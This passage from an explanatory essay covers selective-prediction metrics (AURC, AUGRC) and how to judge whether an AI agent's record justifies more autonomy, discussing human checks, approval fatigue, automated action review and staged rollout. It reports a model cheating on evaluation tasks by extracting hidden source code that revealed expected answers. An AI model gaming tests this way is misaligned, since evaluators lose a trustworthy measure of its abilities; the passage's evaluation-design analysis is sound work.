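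The stated figures do not have to be calibrated for this purpose, because only their order matters. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes good calibration from good selection. A model that states 80% for every answer and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to withhold. Another model might state 20% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one. Its figures are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 15% would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

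### The area under the curve, and an alternative

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). With ten answers, it is the average of the ten selective risks, and lower is better. A's AURC is 0.324 and B's is 0.307, so B scores better on this measure.

This result is odd because A is right more often and ranks its answers better. A's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.67, while B's is 0.5, no better than chance. A does badly on AURC because its one confident mistake counts in all ten selective risks and is the only answer included in the first.

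Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show how much each mistake counts toward the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Let G be the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that of the mistake. For a large set of answers, AURC is the average error with each mistake weighted by −ln(1 − G). These weights average 1 over all answers but rise steeply at the highest confidence levels. A mistake at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th 4.6.

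*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* objects to this weighting, gives a similar example with 20 predictions, and argues that averaging selective risk over many thresholds does not give a sensible overall score. It proposes the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), which averages the silent failure rate instead. In the ten-answer example, AUGRC is 0.13 for A and 0.22 for B, so A scores better. A mistake still counts for more when the model is more confident, but its weight rises only in proportion to its place in the ranking.

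For a large set of answers, AUGRC depends on just two things, the overall success rate q and the AUROC r:

AUGRC = (1 − r) × q × (1 − q) + ½ × (1 − q)²

If a model is right on 80% of all questions, AUGRC is 0.10 when its confidence is random, 0.06 when r is 0.75 and 0.02 when the ranking is perfect. Raising q or r always lowers AUGRC but does not always lower AURC, as the example shows.

The choice of area can change which methods rank highest. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* ranked 13 methods of scoring confidence on six image data sets, and the top three changed on five of the six when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and whose confidence scores ranked its answers less well. The better method scored worse because of a few confident mistakes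 among its 446, mostly on pictures that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Benchmarks for language models can also contain wrong answer keys. If a model confidently gives the right answer but the key is wrong, AURC penalizes the model heavily. But the evidence on changed rankings comes from image classifiers, so it doesn't show how often the choice of area metric would change how language models rank.

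Luo and colleagues, by contrast, defend AURC's emphasis on confident answers, arguing that those are the ones that remain when a user raises the confidence threshold. They train language models with a reward based on AURC's weights. Because AURC penalises mistakes but gives no signal for correct answers, their reward adds the same weight for a correct answer as it subtracts for a wrong one. They report that this gives a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for correctness or calibration.

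Both arguments have merit because they suit different users. Someone who will accept only the most confident 30% of answers is better off with B, which makes no mistakes among them, while A gets one of its top three answers wrong. A is better at every coverage from 50% upwards. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* suggests calculating the area over only part of the curve when an application rules out some levels of coverage. AUGRC is the safer summary for comparing methods for no particular use, since lower accuracy or worse ranking of answers can't improve a model's score. Publishing the curve itself lets users examine the range they need.

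### A minimum report

A fairly short set of figures is enough to judge a model that may decline to answer. The table gives these figures for the original 1,000-case system, treating its cases as benchmark questions. As before, the system would have been right on 220 of the 400 cases it declined. The curve's points at coverage below 60% are invented for illustration.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% |
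| Share correct of all questions | 57% |
| Share correct of attempted questions | 95% |
| Silent failure rate | 3% |
| Selective risk at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% coverage | 2%, 3%, 5%, 11%, 21% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 79% |
| Average score when a wrong answer loses 4 points | 0.45 |
| The same score if it always answered | −0.05 |
| The same score if it always declined | 0 |

The report should also give the number of questions, the exact instructions, including the stated penalty, and the model's effort setting. Some questions have no right answer, perhaps because they are ambiguous or the information doesn't exist. The report should count these separately, because declining is the correct response and a forced answer will be wrong.

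The last two rows are baselines for judging the model's refusals. If always declining scores higher than the model, a user who penalizes errors that heavily is better off not using the model for such questions. If always answering scores higher, the model's refusals lower its score overall. In the table, the model beats both baselines, so its refusals are worthwhile at a penalty of 4.

With the raw counts, a reader can repeat the comparison for any other penalty. At a penalty of 1, the refusals lower the score, just as they lost money earlier when a deferral cost half as much as an error. The system and the always-answering baseline score the same at a penalty of about 1.2, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 55%. The system's success rate on the questions it declined is also 55%, so declining them helps only users who require more confidence than that.

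## Deciding whether an agent's record justifies more autonomy

Before anyone records the result of an AI agent's task, the agent may stop to ask a question, a permission system may block an action, and a reviewer may reject or repair the finished work. Each of these checks tends to remove likely failures, so the success rate on accepted work partly reflects the checking. Giving the agent more autonomy usually means relaxing one of these checks, so the organisation needs to know how the agent would do without it.

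### How each check raises the success rate

Suppose the original 1,000 cases were tasks for an agent, and three checks produced the 400 deferrals. As before, the agent would have succeeded on 220 of the deferred tasks and failed on 180.

| Check | Tasks removed | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Success rate on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Agent stops or asks | 250 | 130 | 120 | 88% |
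| Permission system blocks | 100 | 70 | 30 | 90.8% |
| Reviewer rejects | 50 | 20 | 30 | 95% |

The agent's own decisions to stop raise the success rate from 79% to 88%. The last seven points come from the permission system and the reviewer. If the organisation dropped the reviewer because of the 95% rate, it would accept 50 more tasks, and its failures would double from 30 to 60.

The effect of removing a check also depends on the checks that come after it. Without the permission system, the 100 tasks it blocked would reach the reviewer, who might catch all 30 failures among them or none. We can't tell from the log, because the reviewer never saw those tasks.

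Repairs are harder to spot than rejections, because a repaired task stays in the record as a success. If the reviewer had corrected 40 of the 570 successes before accepting them, the agent would have gotten 530 of the 600 accepted tasks right on its own, or 88%.

### What developers report about human help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

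The figure puts limits on what the agents could have done alone. Suppose they succeeded on 60 of 100 such tasks, and people intervened in 32 of the 60. If every intervention was essential, the agents would have succeeded alone on 28. If none was, they would have succeeded on all 60. (This assumes that interventions did not cause any of the 40 failures.)

To narrow that range, an evaluator needs to know why people stepped in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by apparent cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Many interruptions were therefore not rescues, although Claude did the sorting and may have misread some of them.

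The agent's own reasons for stopping are just as mixed. The most common, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 12% were to request missing passwords or access. An evaluator who counts every stop as an avoided failure would overestimate how well the agent knows its limits.

Human help can also leave no trace in the finished work. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. People helped resolve 76% of these difficulties, mostly by adding context or diagnosing the problem, and took over the work in only 0.7%. These are recollections of the worst moment in each task, so they are weak evidence about how often agents need help. But they suggest that counting human edits would miss most of the help people give.

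Open-source software provides a more public record. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,799 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents submitted and people reviewed. Maintainers merged 63% of them. The researchers inspected 717 by hand. Of those merged, 79.1% showed no sign of help, 15.4% needed feedback or edits from reviewers, and the rest were unclear. Of those rejected, only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

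If these shares hold for all 9,799 pull requests, maintainers merged about 50% without visible help and rejected about 13% for a clear failure. The other 37% could count either way, so the agents' unaided acceptance rate might be anywhere from 50% to 87%. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also found that reasons were often missing, with no clear reviewer feedback on 67.9% of the 654 rejected pull requests it examined.

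Comparing agents by merge rate is riskier still. Maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 59% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Among the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, reviewers had helped with 29 of 49 from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Part of that difference may come from the projects, since some review more strictly than others.

### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence

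According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% could mean that nearly all the requests were sound, or that users had stopped reading them.

Anthropic tested the second possibility by swapping one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If one request in ten were bad and users rejected only 13.6% of those, they would still approve 98.6% of all requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, an organisation can't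 treat a 97% approval rate as a 97% success rate.

A task-level record can also omit actions that automated checks blocked. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. A second AI agent reviewed the 720 that reached outside a restricted environment and denied seven. After four of those denials, the coding agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If the four tasks it continued later succeeded, a log of finished tasks would count them as successes and leave out the denied actions.

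A fall in interventions doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become more reliable, either. Experienced Claude Code users let it act without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic explains that they have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *Wink* (2026) reports a live trial of a system that detects and corrects a coding agent's misbehaviour, in which interventions per session fell by 4.2%. Users benefit from that reduction while the correction system is running, but it isn't evidence that the underlying agent improved.

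Intervention rates are more informative alongside success rates. Inside Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled. Inattentive supervision could explain the drop in interventions but would not normally raise the success rate.

### What matters is success on the added tasks

Suppose the organisation lowers the agent's confidence threshold so that it commits on 800 of the 1,000 tasks instead of 600. If it succeeds on 70% of the 200 added tasks, which it used to defer, it gains 140 successes, but its failures triple from 30 to 90. Its success rate on the tasks it commits to falls from 95% to (570 + 140) ÷ 800 = 88.75%.

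The old record contains no results for those 200 tasks. On that record alone, the new rate could be anywhere from 71.25% (if they all fail) to 96.25% (if they all succeed).

The new total can also hide a bad decision. At the earlier costs of $100 per error and $20 per deferral, the agent should act only where it succeeds more than 80% of the time.

| Success rate on the 200 added tasks | New committed success rate | Added failures | Effect on total cost |
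|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10 | saves $3,000 |
| 85% | 92.5% | 30 | saves $1,000 |
| 70% | 88.75% | 60 | adds $2,000 |
| 35% | 80% | 130 | adds $9,000 |

A manager who checked only that the overall success rate stayed at 80% or above would approve all four changes, including the two that lose money. The 570 old successes raise that rate, but the agent would have achieved them without the changes, so the success rate on the added tasks is the one to compare with 80%.

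An average over 200 tasks can also hide a smaller group worth adding. If the agent would succeed on 47 of the 50 tasks nearest the old threshold and on 93 of the other 150, the overall rate is still 70%. Adding only the first 50 would save $1,000 in deferrals and cost $300 for three errors.

How much evidence an organisation has depends on which check it relaxes. If it removes the reviewer, the added tasks are ones the agent has already finished, so someone can test the rejected work. If it tells the agent to ask fewer questions, the added tasks are ones the agent never completed, so there is no finished work to test. Agreement across repeated runs is not enough to justify releasing these tasks, because an agent can keep giving the same wrong answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions. On 21 of the 94 questions they analysed,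 the agent gave mostly the same answer from run to run but was right in at most a fifth of the runs.

### A change of prompt can change which tasks the agent takes

Organisations often give an agent more autonomy by rewriting its instructions, which can unintentionally change its rule for when to defer. In Aggarwal's forecasting experiment, a panel of figures could greatly increase how often models committed. Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, tested the effect of instructions with 32 short requests (eight tasks in four versions each).

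In one task, the model had a table of quarterly revenue. It could directly answer a question about net revenue in the second quarter. When the user asked only about "revenue", it should have asked whether they meant gross or net. When the user wanted a spreadsheet changed, it should have requested access, and when the user asked about a quarter missing from the table, it should have declined.

The model should have initially held back on 24 of the 32 requests. With ordinary instructions to be helpful, it went ahead on 10 of those 24 (41.7%). When the instructions listed the four possible actions and required it to choose one, it went ahead on 2 (8.3%). Also asking for a confidence score cut this to zero, but the model then chose the right way to hold back on only 14 of the 24, because it tended to decline when it should have asked.

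The audit covered only 24 requests, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 24% to 61% for the first rate and from about 2% to 26% for the second. Unlu used a single model, which produced its responses in a session that also contained the correct answers, and this may have inflated the better results. Scoring also differed between conditions, because a program inferred the action from certain phrases under the ordinary instructions but read it from a labelled field under the others. The test counted only the first action, so it did not show whether the model could finish a task after getting help.

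Still, an organisation that edits an agent's prompt should not rely on the old coverage and success rate until it has rechecked them. The risk is greatest where people used to supply missing information. Unlu cites another benchmark, HiL-Bench, on which leading models passed 75% to 89% of tasks with full information but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out when to ask for it.

### Widening in stages

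The organisation can learn about the added tasks before committing itself by taking one narrow band at a time:

1. Fix the agent's version, prompt and tools, and define the next band, such as refunds with a stated probability of 75% to 80%.
2. Set the success rate the band must reach, and decide how to count cancelled or irregular runs.
3. Draw tasks at random from the band, and have the agent attempt them where someone can check or reverse the result.
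4. If the band passes, let the agent act on that band only.
5. Keep checking the band separately, and withdraw permission if its results deteriorate.

Suppose the required rate is 80% and the sample is 100 tasks. A result of 82 successes would be weak evidence that a band meets the requirement, because a band with a true rate of 78% could easily produce it. If the organisation requires at least 87 successes, a band with a true rate of exactly 80% will pass less than 5% of the time.

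| True success rate in the band | Chance of 87 or more successes in 100 |
|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 85% | 35% |
| 90% | 88% |

The test will turn away many bands at 85%, which would have saved a little money. A larger sample would catch more of them.

The trial should end at the fourteenth failure, because the band can no longer reach the pass mark. If the true rate is 70%, this will happen after about 47 tasks on average, and the trial will produce 14 failures instead of the 30 expected from a full run. Stopping early for failure can't cause a bad band to pass, but repeating a failed trial until it passes can. With five attempts, a band with a true rate of exactly 80% has about a one in five chance of passing. A band that fails should therefore stay closed until something relevant has changed, such as the model or the information it receives.

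After widening the agent's autonomy, the organisation could withdraw permission whenever a new block of 100 tasks from the band contains more than 20 failures. An agent that still succeeds on 90% of the band's tasks would almost never trigger this rule, while one whose success rate had dropped to 70% would trigger it about 98% of the time. Monitoring only the overall success rate would be much less sensitive, because if the band makes up a tenth of committed tasks, a 20-point fall within it lowers the overall rate by only two points.

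A trial of this kind is usually too small when errors are serious. In the earlier example of large payments, where an error costs $10,000, the agent should act only if it fails less than 0.2% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 tasks without a failure. If nobody can safely run that many tasks, a person should keep approving the payments.

Anthropic released *auto mode*, which replaces many of Claude Code's permission requests with an automated check, in stages and with a stopping rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for one subscription plan in March and general availability in July. In August, Anthropic made it the default on several plans but left it optional for large organisations. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. However, the stages widened access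 by type of customer. People who opt in to a preview may give an agent different work from people who get it by default, so good results at one stage are only partial evidence about the next.

### How to count the runs left out

A trial also produces runs that are neither clear successes nor clear failures, and how the evaluator counts them can decide the result. Suppose an agent needs a success rate of 80%, and it succeeds on 70 tasks, fails on 10 and has unclear results on another 20. Its success rate is 70% if the unclear runs count as failures, 87.5% if they are excluded and 90% if they count as successes. The agent misses the requirement only if they count as failures.

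METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an extreme case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). Its main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

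| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the 71-hour figure depends heavily on extrapolation, as its wide interval shows. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

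When deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because the organisation needs the work done within its rules. The resulting success rate may understate what the agent could have done without cheating, but the organisation can't rely on success it has not seen. It is reasonable to discard a run that failed for a reason unrelated to the agent or the task, such as a power cut. Discarding runs that time out needs more care, because long and difficult tasks are more likely to time out.

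Ordinary usage logs can also omit abandoned work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. An AI model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. The researchers note that some sessions may be missing from the data because users gave up. If the missing sessions made up 10% of the true total and each deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

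Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions captured, a common cause of the low rating was the user interrupting before the agent had produced anything useful. Those unfinished attempts count as failures, even though the agent might have succeeded if the user had waited.

### Retraining on accepted tasks

Developers may retrain a deployed agent, or the model that predicts its success, on the agent's past results. If those results come only from tasks the agent accepted, retraining can reinforce existing mistakes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*.

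Suppose 10% of refund requests are domestic and 90% are foreign, and the system would succeed on all of them. Its predictions depend on a single number, θ, which can't be negative. Its predicted probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ) for a domestic refund and one minus that for a foreign one. It commits to a refund when this probability is at least 50%.

If θ starts at 1, the system predicts a 73% chance of success for domestic refunds and 27% for foreign ones, so it handles only the domestic refunds, and all of them succeed. Retraining on those results raises θ to the maximum the developer allows. If that maximum is 3, the predictions become 95% and 5%. The system is now more confident that it should defer foreign refunds, although it has no record of one failing. It succeeds at 100% of the refunds it commits to while needlessly deferring 90% of its work.

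Training on outcomes for every request would set θ to zero. Both predictions would then be 50%, which is poorly calibrated but just high enough for the system to accept everything.

The example is extreme because the model can't raise one prediction without lowering the other. A more flexible model could predict success for both kinds of refund. But it would still have no results from foreign refunds to learn from, so its prediction for those would depend on its design.

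This kind of retraining corrects overconfidence better than it corrects excessive caution, because developers can discover a system's errors only on the tasks it accepts. Overconfidence also becomes harder to correct when something else filters the system's work. In the 1,000-task example, a developer who trains only on accepted work will miss the 30 failures that the permission system blocked and the 30 that the reviewer rejected. The developer should keep those tasks in the training data and label them as failures where someone has confirmed that they were.

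Deploying a model can also change the cases it receives, which is what the word *performative* refers to. Loan applicants may alter their finances to meet a lender's criteria, and users who see an agent working unsupervised may start giving it harder tasks. Earlier theoretical work showed that repeated retraining can still settle on a stable model if these changes are mild enough and the developer sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when the developer sees outcomes only for accepted cases.

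Their remedy is to include the rejected cases in training and assume nearly the worst about them. For each one, the developer sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of success, and training penalises the model using whichever value makes its prediction look worse. They prove that each retrained model then stays within a limited distance of the model that full information would have produced. This distance shrinks as the system accepts more cases or the developer narrows the ranges. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training on every outcome.

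How useful this method is depends on what the developer knows about the deferred cases. In the refund example, if the chance of success on a foreign refund could be anything from 0% to 100%, the method gives predictions of about 53% and 47%. These are far less extreme than 95% and 5%, but the system still defers every foreign refund. If the developer knows that at least half of foreign refunds would succeed, the method sets θ to zero and the system accepts them all.

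Past results can supply such limits when a system used to accept a type of case and later stopped. If foreign refunds succeeded 90% of the time last month, and their success rate can change by at most five percentage points a month, the plausible range is 85% to 95% now and 80% to 100% a month later. The range widens each month without new outcomes, so the developer needs to regularly audit a random sample of deferred cases to keep it narrow.
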